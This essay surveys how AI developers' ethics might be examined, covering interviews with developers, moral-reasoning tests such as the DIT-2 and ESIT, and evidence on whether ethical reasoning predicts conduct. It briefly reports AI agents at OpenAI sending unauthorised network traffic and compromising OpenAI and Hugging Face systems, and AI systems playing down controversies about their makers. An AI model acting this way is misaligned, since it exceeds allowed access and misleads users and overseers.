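# Examining the Ethics of AI Developers: What Can Be Tested and Who Could Do It

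## What it means to examine a developer's ethics

An AI developer is a person who designs, trains or directs the building of an AI system. An AI company is the organisation that employs developers and releases the system. Laws and news reports often call the company a "developer" too, so readers can easily mistake an examination of one for an examination of the other. People who worry about the values of AI systems have proposed examining the systems' developers through tests of moral reasoning, licences, character checks or formal investigations. These proposals share much the same reasoning, which is that developers' choices affect how a system treats people. Developers choose the data it learns from, the objective they train it towards, the limits they place on it and, at the top of a company, when to release it to the public.

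The Dutch child benefit scandal, which brought down a government, is one example. The ethicist Tricia Griffin recalls in *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University article about her doctoral thesis, that someone set an algorithm's parameters so that it rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to be fraudsters. She adds that nobody thought of including the developers in the public conversation about the scandal.

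Less dramatic systems also reflect their makers' choices. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, describes three months spent watching developers at a small Swiss-Maltese foundation build a system that writes reports on international conferences. Wu argues that developers' worldviews enter a model at every step, from how they frame the problem to which performance measure they pick, and that ethical audits mostly miss this because auditors arrive after the model is finished. Wu proposes that an observer inside the lab keep a running record, though the case for this rests on a single, friendly organisation.

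### Four things an examiner could look at

The phrase "the ethics of AI developers" can mean at least four different things. One is a person's moral reasoning, or how they justify a choice between conflicting moral claims. An examiner can assess this with a written test such as the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rank the considerations they find most important in set dilemmas. Another is a person's character and record, for which the evidence includes complaints, dismissals, court judgments, and accounts from former colleagues.

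An examiner can also look at the organisation's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies that AI companies publish, including whether staff can speak up. One company received 25 per cent on that item because its policy for raising concerns promised neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. Finally, an examiner can test the behaviour of the system itself without meeting anyone who built it.

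A pass on one of these does not imply a pass on another. A developer told Griffin about building a credit model for a bank whose customers had no credit history. The only data were demographic, and the developer noticed that the model lent much less to women than to men. The developer told the boss, who answered, "Ah, it is what it is." The developer saw the moral problem and raised it with the right superior, so would probably have done well on a test of moral reasoning, and a background check would have found nothing. But the bank's conduct and the model both still look poor.

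A chatbot can also sound more committed to ethics than the company that made it. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared four companies' chatbots with the companies' documents and websites. All four chatbots gave broad accounts of why human rights and democratic values matter, but the researchers judged that the companies' commitment to responsible AI was not very deep. A company's written rules don't settle how its system behaves either. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) quote several companies' promises of fair or truthful systems and report that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

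### Examination, audit and independence

An examination assesses a person's moral reasoning, character or conduct against a stated standard. In an audit, someone who did not do the work uses evidence to check an organisation or a system against stated criteria. Wu describes an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, which hired an outside auditor to check its AI projects against its own published principles. "Fair" is too vague to check, so the auditor turned it into narrower statements, including one about using robust and inclusive datasets, and looked for evidence of each in interviews and company documents.

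That auditor came from outside, but AstraZeneca had hired it and written the principles. An examiner is independent to the extent that the examined party does not control its pay, access, appointment or publication, and it may be independent in only some of these. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard, under which the checker takes no pay from the organisation and does not answer to it, even when working inside its building. They also ask what the checker can do after a disagreement, and write that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

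Four questions follow for any scheme that claims to examine the ethics of the people who build AI:

1. What is the standard, and who wrote it?
2. Who is the examiner? It might be a professional body, a court, a third-party evaluator (an outside body that tests a company's systems or safety practices) or even an AI judge, a language model that does the grading. What does the examiner need from the examined party?
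3. What evidence does the examiner see? Answers to a questionnaire are cheap to collect and easy to rehearse. Records of conduct are harder to fake and harder to get.
4. What happens to someone who fails?

A scheme could do well on all four and still be useless as a forecast. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later behaviour. To measure it, a researcher needs test scores and a later record of conduct for the same people. If an employer rejects everyone below the pass mark, the researcher can't learn how those people would have behaved in the job and can compare only candidates who scored well. Predictive validity is harder still to measure for ethics because misconduct is rare and people hide it.

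### What forty developers said about their work

Examining developers' ethics makes sense only if they have decisions to make. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) draws on interviews that Griffin held with 40 developers between February and October 2022. She recruited them through LinkedIn and by referral, and checked that each one built AI systems. They worked on several continents, in fields from healthcare to defence, and 22 had doctorates. Because developers fear reprisals from employers, she promised them anonymity and agreed with them not to discuss specific projects.

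The researchers published the interviews in two parts, one on how much developers can decide and one on how wisely they do it. In the first, the interviewees tended to describe themselves as well-meaning technicians with neutral tools. Seventeen called the occupation neither ethical nor unethical, largely because the field was so new that nobody had asked. Their accounts of their daily work don't fit this description very well, since they spoke of deciding, often alone, what data to keep, what to optimise for, and how much fairness to trade for safety. The researchers use the term "veiled agency" for making ethical decisions while thinking of them as engineering.

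Interviewees' formal authority varied. Griffin asked whether they could pause a project, or pull a module from production, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, thirteen could only take the matter to a manager, seven said no, and three were not asked. Interviewees thought that senior people had more of this power than junior people, and that everyone had less once a system was in use.

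The other part of the work concerns practical wisdom, the trained ability to find the right thing to do in a particular situation. In the previous five years, 27 of the 40 had been unsure what the ethical course was while working with a dataset or a model. Griffin asked where they went for help, or where they would go. Fifteen named colleagues or teammates, 11 named management, and nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the community that the system affected. None mentioned consulting a code of ethics, though nearly 100 such codes exist for AI. Eleven had no ethics training, and only one had taken a university course devoted to ethics. All 38 whom Griffin asked thought developers should get ethics training.

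Four people said they knew what was right but could not do it. Three of them left the team or the company.

Griffin concludes that developers want to act well but lack the skill. That may be a little generous, since the interviewees were volunteers willing to talk about ethics, and the evidence is what they said about themselves. The interviews also ended a month before ChatGPT came out. They are still a useful warning to an examiner that the developers of a bad system can include one who never noticed a problem, one who noticed and kept quiet, and one who objected and was overruled.

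### The problem of many hands

Griffin's interviews also raise an older difficulty in the ethics of organisations, known as the problem of many hands. Dozens or hundreds of developers may each do something morally negligible, while their combined actions matter a great deal morally. They also inherit and alter one another's systems. An interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) described current AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits." If 300 people contributed to a harmful product, an examiner could question every one of them and find nobody who had done anything bad enough to fail the examination.

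Better procedure will not remove the difficulty entirely. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves mathematically that if the members of a group decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully to the decision, responsibility will in some cases be spread over more than one of them. Preventing this requires making some members' contributions meaningless, which would be undesirable in a safety review.

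Later studies find the same thing at companies building with generative AI. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and held the organisation responsible if the agent's behaviour was not reproducible. The developers put risks to the product ahead of wider ones such as job losses. The study covers a single company, and IBM staff did part of the analysis, though the candid quotations suggest that interviewees were not simply reciting policy.

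An examination might focus on product managers, because engineers and ethics staff tend to regard them as the gatekeepers who decide whether a concern gets time and money. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The managers instead saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards that leadership had set. Some assumed that another team had already approved whatever needed approving. In the survey, 77 per cent named lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge for them or their team.

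Respondents whose leaders had committed to responsible AI had roughly two to four times higher odds of having adopted any given safeguard, such as bias testing or an audit. These are self-reports, many from people who use generative AI tools at work but don't build them, and the survey cannot establish that the leaders caused the difference. Still, the finding is some reason to put less emphasis than Griffin does on the skill of individuals and more on the people who run the firm.

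For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where almost everyone is morally committed. The interviewees still differed on what counted as an ethical problem, and their profession, role and institution shaped which problems they noticed and which they could act on. An examiner who tested their sincerity would therefore learn very little about the systems they produce.

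Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest attaching a name to each decision in a record written before anyone acts on it. They point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, so the record has to include earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. They cite events at OpenAI in 2026. Engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Between those months, the agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. A sign-off sheet for a product launch leaves out choices such as whether to investigate odd traffic further.

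The named person would not carry the blame for the whole institution. Griffin similarly argues in the Maastricht article that companies or their chief executives should bear legal liability, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. This makes the examiner's job more manageable. Asking whether each of 300 employees is a good person is hopeless, but a particular employee can be expected to explain why they classed an incident as minor.

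### Whose standard?

Even when judging one decision by one named developer, an examiner needs a standard to measure it against, and people disagree about ethics, including those who work in AI. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) put dilemmas about AI agents to 11 people who develop, market or sell them. Some based their answers on the customer's wishes and the law, some on technical safeguards, and some on the good of society. Most kept to one approach across the scenarios. Eleven interviews are too few to establish how common each approach is, but an earlier, larger survey that the paper builds on found that practitioners leaned towards fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the American public put more weight on safety, privacy and performance.

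Researchers do not share a main worry, either. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most, the researchers named malicious use most often, but it made up only 11 per cent of replies. Existential risk made up 3 per cent.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone acted in good faith, because the values themselves conflict. Griffin mentions half a dozen definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy at once. In the bank example, suppose that 80 per cent of one group of applicants would repay a loan and 50 per cent of another. The bank might aim to approve the same share of each group, or it might aim for equal error rates, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of refusal in both groups and those who would default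 have the same chance of approval. With those repayment figures, it can do both only if applicants who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than those who would default, which would make its approvals no better than chance. Two conscientious developers could choose differently here, and an examiner who failed one of them would be taking sides in an unresolved dispute.

The usual reply is that professions have always enforced ethical standards without first agreeing on a moral theory. A medical board can strike off a doctor for falsifying records because it enforces a minimum standard, which prohibits things that nearly every moral outlook condemns. A minimum standard for computing could include the rule in the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, quoted by Griffin, that members fully disclose what a system can do and where its limits lie. The reviews that Rosenbacke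 and colleagues propose would work in a similar way. People who disagree about fairness can still agree on whether somebody answered a warning, and the reviews would judge whether the decision-maker answered warnings in writing, disclosed the evidence and admitted the uncertainty.

I think the reply mostly succeeds, though it buys less than many advocates of examination hope for.

A bank that concealed the gap between men and women in its lending would fail a minimum standard, but that standard would not determine which definition of fairness the developer should use. For AI developers, the minimum is also written down but mostly not enforced. As Griffin notes, they do not form an organised profession, and a licensing board could govern them only if they first organised and agreed to it.

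## A moral reasoning test given to computing students

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is the best-known written test of moral reasoning. The psychologist James Rest developed it in the 1970s from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who presented people with moral dilemmas and studied how they justified their answers. Researchers have given the DIT to computing and engineering students in several countries.

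Kohlberg concluded that moral reasoning develops in six stages, two at each of three levels. At the preconventional level, which he associated with young children, a person thinks first about avoiding punishment (stage 1) and later about what they can get in return for helping someone (stage 2). At the conventional level, they want others to think well of them (stage 3) and then come to value law and order (stage 4). Some adolescents and adults reach the postconventional level, where they treat laws as revisable agreements (stage 5) or appeal to ethical principles they think apply to everyone (stage 6). Researchers often call postconventional reasoning "principled".

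### How the test works

Kohlberg interviewed people, but Rest's test gives them a list of considerations and records which ones they choose. *About the DIT*, from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, defends this method by arguing that people have limited insight into their own thinking, so their explanations are a poor guide to it.

The current version, the DIT-2, has five dilemmas and takes 30 to 45 minutes. Francois, Mehrabi Kochenbyoki and colleagues, in *How Good Is Engineering Students' Moral Reasoning?*, reproduce one of them. Mrs Bennett is 62, is dying of colon cancer and is in terrible pain. She asks her doctor for more painkiller, knowing that it would probably hasten her death. The person taking the test then does three things:

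1. They decide whether the doctor should give her the larger dose. They may also answer that they can't decide.
2. They rate 12 considerations by importance. One is whether the doctor would be legally responsible for malpractice, and another is whether only God should decide when a person's life should end.
3. They rank the four considerations that they find most important.

The decision in the first step does not affect the main score, so two people who disagree about what the doctor should do get the same score if they rank the same considerations highest.

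Each consideration contains just enough of an argument for someone who already reasons that way to recognise it. A few sound impressive but mean nothing. Someone who ranks these highly is probably choosing them for how they sound, or not reading, and the scorers discard a questionnaire if this happens too often. They also check for random answers, missing answers and people who rate everything alike, though all these checks catch careless test-takers more reliably than clever ones.

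The main score, the P-score, depends only on the ranking. A principled item scores 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and all other items score nothing. The maximum for one dilemma is therefore 10 points, and multiplying by 10 gives a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who ranks principled items first, third and fourth, and the question about malpractice second, gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, or a score of 70 on that dilemma. The P-score for the whole test is the average across the dilemmas.

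A newer score, the N2, also uses the ratings. It rewards people for giving priority to principled items and for rating self-interested items lower than principled ones. Freeborn, Sweeney and Major (2026), in *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)*, give the formula for a version of the test written for engineers:

N2 = P + 3 × (average rating of principled items − average rating of self-interested items) ÷ standard deviation of all those ratings

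Here P runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two engineers both have a P of 0.42 and rate principled items at 4.0 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. One rates self-interested items at 3.2 and gets an N2 of 2.42. The other rates them at 3.8 and gets 0.92. They ranked principled items equally highly, but the second engineer gave self-interest nearly as much weight as principle. The DIT-2's scorers put N2 on a scale much closer to that of the P-score, so N2 scores from the two tests can't be compared.

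### Scores of computing and engineering students

Staehr and Byrne (2003), in *Using the defining issues test for evaluating computer ethics teaching*, tested final-year computing undergraduates at La Trobe University in Australia at the start and end of a semester. One group was taking a course on the professional environment that included computer ethics, and a control group was not. Scores rose in both groups, but significantly more among those taking the course.

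The researchers then found that the difference came from the female students. In their conference paper of the same title, Staehr and Byrne had reported that gender made no significant difference. In the journal paper, they detected no extra benefit for the men who took the course, so it is hard to credit the course with improving computing students' moral reasoning in general.

British results were weaker. In Jagger and Strain (2007), *Assessing students' ethical development in computing with the defining issues test*, computing students had low P-scores on average, and their overall scores varied widely. The researchers had trouble matching each student's first questionnaire to the second, which left them with a small sample. Their interviews suggested that interpreting a student's score required knowing how important the student thought ethics was.

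Jagger (2011), in *Moral judgment in computing undergraduates*, describes two further studies of first-year students, who received the same lectures, debates and decision-making exercises. The first study found a significant increase in moral judgment, while the second found a small decrease that could easily have been due to chance. Jagger's conference paper, *Measuring Moral Judgment in Computing Undergraduates Using the Defining Issues Test*, reports that the increase was in the N2 score and that the second study was larger and better designed. Jagger suspects that age explains some of the difference, because the second group was younger. Both groups scored far below the American average.

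A computing degree may not raise the score much either. Holland (2011), in *Do higher education computing degree courses develop the level of moral judgement*, compared people about to start university, final-year students and postgraduates at one British institution, and found little difference between them in postconventional thinking. Holland questioned whether IT students' moral judgement was good enough for them to count as professionals. That is a lot to conclude from one institution, and the study compared different people at each stage instead of following the same people over time.

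Francois and colleagues, master's students at the Swiss technical university EPFL, pooled 27 studies that used the DIT-2 on engineering students. The average P-score was 32.53 and the average N2 score was 32.59. That P-score works out to about 3.25 points out of 10 per dilemma, only slightly more than someone would earn by ranking one principled item second and no other principled items.

The EPFL review found that scores rose over an engineering degree, though by less than in most other subjects. This finding is based on only three studies that followed students over time. Ethics modules shorter than four weeks had little effect, while programmes of roughly four to 12 weeks did better. General ethics courses produced larger gains than modules of engineering cases taught within another course.

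*Measuring Ethical Development of Engineering Students Across Universities and Class Years*, a larger single study, also found a rise. In autumn 2020, 500 undergraduates at two American universities took a shortened DIT-2 with three dilemmas. First-year students had an average N2 score of 33.90, and final-year students averaged 38.74. The gap between the universities was bigger, at 40.00 against 33.63. The researchers suggest that the higher-scoring university included ethics in more of its courses, but they compared only the civil engineering curricula, and civil engineering students made up a tenth of the sample.

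These averages are a poor guide to any one person's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen final-year student in that study would outscore a randomly chosen first-year only about 60 per cent of the time. The test is also imprecise for individuals. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development puts its reliability at around 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. Given the spread of scores at the two universities, someone who got 40 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from the high 20s to the low 50s. An employer that set a pass mark of 40 would often reject one person and hire another because of random error. The problem is much smaller when researchers compare groups of students, which is how most of them have used the test.

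Even then, a rise in scores after a course may have other causes. Grant (2016), in *Improving Business and ICT Ethics Education*, gave the DIT-2 to more than 400 students of information technology management before and after an ethics course. Some of them also did an exercise called appreciative inquiry, in which people discuss what already works well. Grant found significant changes after the course, and further changes in some elements of moral judgment among students who did the exercise. But the two groups were three years apart, and Grant acknowledges that having the researcher teach the course may have influenced the outcome.

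### Versions for engineers and AI practitioners

The DIT's dilemma about Mrs Bennett's doctor has little in common with work on a credit model, and several groups have tried to write a test closer to technical work. The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT), which Jason Borenstein and colleagues published in 2010, keeps the DIT's method but uses six dilemmas that a scientist or engineer might meet at work. According to the Online Ethics Center's summary of their validation study, several, but not all, of the stand-alone ethics classes improved students' scores significantly compared with a control group.

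Freeborn and colleagues offered 154 members of the engineering faculty at the University of Alabama $30 to complete the ESIT, and 52 did. The researchers had to discard 14 of the questionnaires because respondents had left too many gaps or ranked nonsense items too highly. The remaining 38 respondents scored lower than most groups of students in earlier studies. The table gives P-scores on the 0 to 100 scale.

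| Group | Number | P-score | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty who teach ethics topics | 20 | 42.2 | 2.13 |
| Faculty who do not, or did not answer | 18 | 39.8 | 1.58 |
| Students with ethics training, mostly in their third or fourth year | 425 | 52.3 | 3.33 |
| Students without ethics training | 25 | 48.9 | 2.63 |
| Students in an introductory course, mostly first-years | 63 | 51.6 | 2.51 |
| Students in a final-year seminar | 81 | 48.7 | 2.64 |
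| Students who had taken a course on ethical decisions | 20 | 46.0 | 3.46 |

The difference between the two faculty groups was not statistically significant. Freeborn and colleagues did not run a statistical test comparing faculty with students, who took the ESIT at different places and times. They suggest that the faculty had received less ethics training than today's students. Only 15 of the 38 faculty reported that their engineering education had covered ethics.

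The result can also be read differently. In a dilemma about industrial lubricants leaking into groundwater, 24 of the 38 faculty members ranked a conventional consideration first, meaning one about laws or accepted practice, and earned no points for it. But an engineer who finds a leak and thinks first about environmental law does not seem morally backward, and most people living nearby would probably welcome that response.

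*Measuring Ethical Development* acknowledges that respect for norms helps engineers follow safety codes. This complicates using the DIT or the ESIT to license developers. A licensing board mostly enforces rules, such as the duty to disclose a system's limits, and the P-score gives no credit for putting a rule first simply because it is the rule.

Goldsmith, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Ethical Thinking about AI*, object to the DIT and the tests derived from it. They argue that these tests build in a single, duty-based ethical theory and can only show whether people recognise a relevant issue when they see it on a list. AI developers often face problems that nobody has yet identified as ethical. The researchers would rather assess how well a student can describe a new technology and the parts of life it will affect, and how responsible the student feels for the consequences.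 They hoped that such a test could show whether graduates were ready to work in AI. However, they published only a proposal and a plea for help from testing specialists, so the paper contains no test questions or scores.

*What Would You do?*, by Teo, Teoh and colleagues, describes a free online quiz from Monash University for people who build AI. The quiz has four scenarios and 13 questions, and covers accountability, fairness, privacy and wellbeing, four of the Australian government's eight principles for AI. Each question has four possible answers, worth from 1 to 4 points, and people see the "ideal" answer to each question at the end. Six students and four supervisors wrote the questions and decided which answers were ideal.

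None of the 50 software engineering students who tried the quiz scored 25 per cent or less, which the researchers took as a sign that the students had a basic understanding of ethical AI. The scoring makes this result almost inevitable. The worst answer still earns a point, so if the percentage is a share of the 52 available points, a student could score as low as 25 per cent only by choosing the worst answer to all 13 questions. Someone who guessed at random would average 62.5 per cent and be rated as on track to become an AI ethics expert, the same band that 76 per cent of the students reached. The quiz would be worthless as an examination, though it may still get colleagues talking, which was part of its purpose.

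In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) tested a more careful measure that does not use Kohlberg's theory. They surveyed 474 computing students and professionals, then another 464. Participants rated their agreement with statements about computing and about their own ability to raise ethical concerns. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism felt more able to act and were more confident that workplaces would respond. They also agreed more strongly that technology can solve any problem, a belief that critics of the industry regard as one of its characteristic moral failings. The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference. The index is far better suited to evaluating a course than to selecting staff, because on one item people report whether they are better informed about ethics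 than most of their peers.

### What counts as principled

All of the DIT's scores assume that postconventional reasoning is better than conventional reasoning. The psychologist Carol Gilligan made the most famous objection to that ranking in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys and young men. Gilligan argued that the stages favour a morality of rights and justice over one of care, in which a person asks who depends on them and how to avoid letting those people down. She heard care-based reasoning more often from women.

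Rest's scoring seems vulnerable to this. The DIT groups Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3 under "personal interest", a category that, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, includes both direct advantage to oneself and concern for maintaining good relationships. Rating items in this category highly lowers a person's N2 score.

The Center replies that the test is equally valid for men and women. That answers the charge that women will get lower marks, but Gilligan's deeper complaint was that the scale undervalues care, whoever expresses it. Clancy (2021), in *The Relations between Ethical Reasoning and Moral Intuitions among Engineering Students*, gave 71 students in Shanghai both the ESIT and a questionnaire about moral intuitions. Those who cared more about harm to others tended to have higher P-scores, with a correlation of 0.36, so the test does not simply penalise people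 who care about others. But Gilligan had in mind something closer to loyalty to particular people than concern about harm in general.

The cultural objection is also strongest for loyalty. Clancy gives the example of a Confucian principle, "Show favor to those closest to me". Someone could hold this as a considered principle, but the test would be unlikely to count it as one. Jagger, whose students came from a mixture of cultures, doubts that a test built on universal stages suits international groups and would prefer one based on skills specific to the discipline. Jagger and Strain complain that such tests rely on strongly individualistic ideas of ethics.

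Clancy's students took the ESIT before and after a course on global engineering ethics. Thirteen of the 71 were studying computer science and the rest engineering. Their average P-score rose from 48 to 55, while the average for 319 American students in the ESIT's validation study had risen from 51 to 53. Before the course, the Shanghai students' P-scores did not differ significantly from the Americans', but their N2 scores were lower, which Clancy attributes to the Shanghai students giving more weight to self-interest. By the end of the course, the N2 gap had nearly disappeared.

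Clancy takes this as support for using the test in China. Scores rose mainly because students gave less weight to self-interested considerations, while the weight they gave to conventional ones hardly changed. If the course had instead raised scores by teaching students to care less about social norms, it might have been a subtle way of making them more Western. On the questionnaire about intuitions, the students gave loyalty more weight after the course than before. However, the study had no control group. The students were also at an elite institution, and they took the test in English, which they knew very well.

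Clancy also found no effect of gender, politics or religion on the scores and treats this as evidence that the test is unbiased. This inference is weak, because scores could be similar across these groups in one Shanghai classroom even if the test undervalued an ethic that most of the students shared. The political comparison is also weak, since only nine of the 71 students called themselves conservative.

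In America, DIT scores are related to political attitudes. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports that the correlation is typically between 0.40 and 0.65, and the study of two American universities also found a strong relationship. The way the test was developed may be one reason. Rest found that professionals in political science and philosophy got the highest P-scores, and he used this group to anchor the top of the scale. Its members also tended to make the same choices in the dilemmas, and the Center now measures "humanitarian liberalism" by counting how often a person's choices match theirs.

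Defenders of the test have two answers. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores* responds to a claim by two accounting researchers, Fisher and Sweeney, that the DIT has a political ideology embedded in it. Based on a sample of 115 students, the paper argues that Fisher and Sweeney's result may have come from asking people to place themselves on a seven-point political scale, and that a nine-point scale gives a different result. The Center answers more broadly that DIT scores predict what they should, such as education and professional decision making, even after researchers control for political attitudes and verbal ability.

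That second answer shows that the DIT measures something besides politics, but not that a conservative and a liberal who reason equally well would get equal marks. An employer using the test to choose staff would need to know whether they would. Correlations of this size need not trouble a researcher much, since people who reason differently about morality might well vote differently too, but a rejected job applicant could reasonably object to them.

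There is also some doubt about whether the tests capture how people think about ethical decisions. Cimino, Streiner and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making*, gave students at several universities the DIT-2 and a similar test for engineers, and asked them to draw a map of the ideas they connected with ethical decision-making. The researchers expected students with higher scores to draw richer maps, but found no significant correlation.

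### Who owns and scores the test

Anyone can read the DIT's dilemmas, but buyers of the test also pay to have it marked. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, now at the University of Alabama, runs the test. It was at the University of Minnesota when Staehr and Byrne bought the DIT for their students. The fee depends on the format and the number of people, and according to the Online Ethics Center's *Defining Issues Test (DIT and DIT-2)*, it includes help with scoring and interpreting the results. In the study of two universities, the researchers sent their 500 sets of answers to the Center and received numerical scores back.

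The Center also makes many of the claims for the test's validity. It cites more than 400 published articles and lists many studies by outsiders, including some that are critical, but it has an obvious interest in the outcome. An AI company that bought the DIT for its developers would get an outside examiner and questions it had not written. But the company would still be paying the examiner, and it could decide whom to test and what to do with the scores. The ESIT offers less independence. At Alabama, an engineering professor and two colleagues from the same university marked the engineering faculty's answers, using a key from the people who wrote the test.

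## Whether good moral reasoning predicts good conduct

Rest himself treated moral reasoning as only one of four things a person needs to act well. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (Garcia, Bridges and colleagues, 2024) describes his model, in which a person has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, work out what would be right, care about doing it more than about competing goals, and carry it out despite anxiety, weakness of will or lack of time.

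The developer who told the boss about the bank's credit model did most of this. Another developer with the same score on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) might never have compared men's and women's loans, or might have seen the gap and cared more about the launch date. According to Garcia and colleagues, the researchers You and Bebeau tested students on all four components and found no correlation between a student's ability in one and their ability in another. Garcia and colleagues also ran a year of discussions about values with 14 science faculty members, who got better at noticing ethical issues in set scenarios but no better at reasoning about them.

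Psychologists have still found some connection between moral reasoning and conduct. In 1980, Augusto Blasi reviewed early studies of behaviour such as delinquency, cheating and helping, and most showed a positive relation. Later reviews by Rest and his colleagues suggested a correlation of roughly 0.3 between conduct and scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT). If both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for moral reasoning has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half for conduct, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Education may explain part of this modest link, since educated people tend to score higher on the DIT and may also have more to lose from misconduct.

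### Ethics professors

If practice at moral reasoning made people behave better, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. To test this, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust brought together 18 measures in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014). Most compare ethicists with philosophers who specialise in other areas, and some also include professors from other departments.

Besides using self-reports, the researchers looked up professors' voting records, sent them emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, and observed how audiences behaved at philosophy conferences. The table gives some of the results. For conference behaviour, it compares people at ethics sessions with people at other philosophy sessions.

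| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to the student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Paid the conference fee | 74% | 76% | – |
| Left a cup behind in the room | 17% | 18% | – |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal (self-report) | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Had signed up as an organ donor (self-report) | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave at least 3% of income to charity (self-report) | 66% | 42% | 63% |
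| Gave at least one suspicious answer in the survey | 56% | 56% | – |

Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference between the ethicists and the comparison group. One measure counted against the ethicists. Among obscure philosophy books that were not on the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the other philosophy books.

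The two measures of charity gave different results. Ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers did. But when the researchers promised to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey, the response rate among other philosophers was 67 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without the promise. Among ethicists, it was 59 per cent with or without the promise.

Schwitzgebel and Rust then pooled 17 of the measures, weighting each equally, and found that ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent.

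Ethicists did hold stricter views. Sixty per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. But their views didn't predict their behaviour noticeably better than the other groups' views did. Across all the issues in the survey, the correlation between what people thought right and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

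People's accounts of their own conduct were not a very good guide to it either. According to a result from the email study quoted by BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of student emails answered an average of 64.3 per cent of the ones the researchers sent.

One could object that leaving a cup behind has little in common with hiding a safety problem. Schwitzgebel and Rust concede that they chose measures that were convenient and easy to count, and did not examine, for example, whether ethicists are better at resisting a false ideology. They also note that all the research had come from their own group. Later surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and in China found much the same pattern, with vegetarianism as the main exception.

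The ethicists and the other professors may have differed little in moral reasoning, because they were about equally educated and DIT scores tend to rise with education. Schwitzgebel and Rust did not test for this. Their results bear on whether years of extra study improve conduct, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a developer with a P-score of 15 behaves worse than one with a P-score of 55. People who go into ethics might also have behaved worse if they had become metaphysicians, and researchers cannot assign careers at random to find out.

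Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, call their results a prima facie challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral behaviour, which seems about right. The results at least undermine treating expertise in ethics as evidence of good character when hiring.

### Integrity tests for job applicants

Employers have tried to predict misconduct for decades, and unlike philosophers, they can check their predictions against disciplinary records. *“Integrity testing” for personnel selection* (1993) reports that a 1988 US law barred almost all private employers from giving job applicants lie detector tests, and that the market for written integrity tests grew. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used written tests, mainly for less skilled jobs such as shop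 work.

There are two kinds of integrity test. In an overt test, applicants answer direct questions about their attitudes to theft and other dishonesty, and sometimes about things they have stolen. In a personality-based test, the purpose is disguised and the questions are about traits such as reliability and sociability. Publishers of personality-based tests disagree about what the tests measure, naming traits that include hostility, the work ethic and moral reasoning. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspect that most of these tests really measure conscientiousness.

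Ones and colleagues collected 665 correlations between test scores and behaviour at work, based on 576,464 data points. They adjusted the correlations upwards for two reasons. Supervisors' ratings and company records measure behaviour imperfectly, which weakens any correlation with them. Employers also tend to hire high scorers and dismiss dishonest staff, so the people left to study are more alike than the original applicants. In studies that tested people and measured their job performance later, the corrections raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.31.

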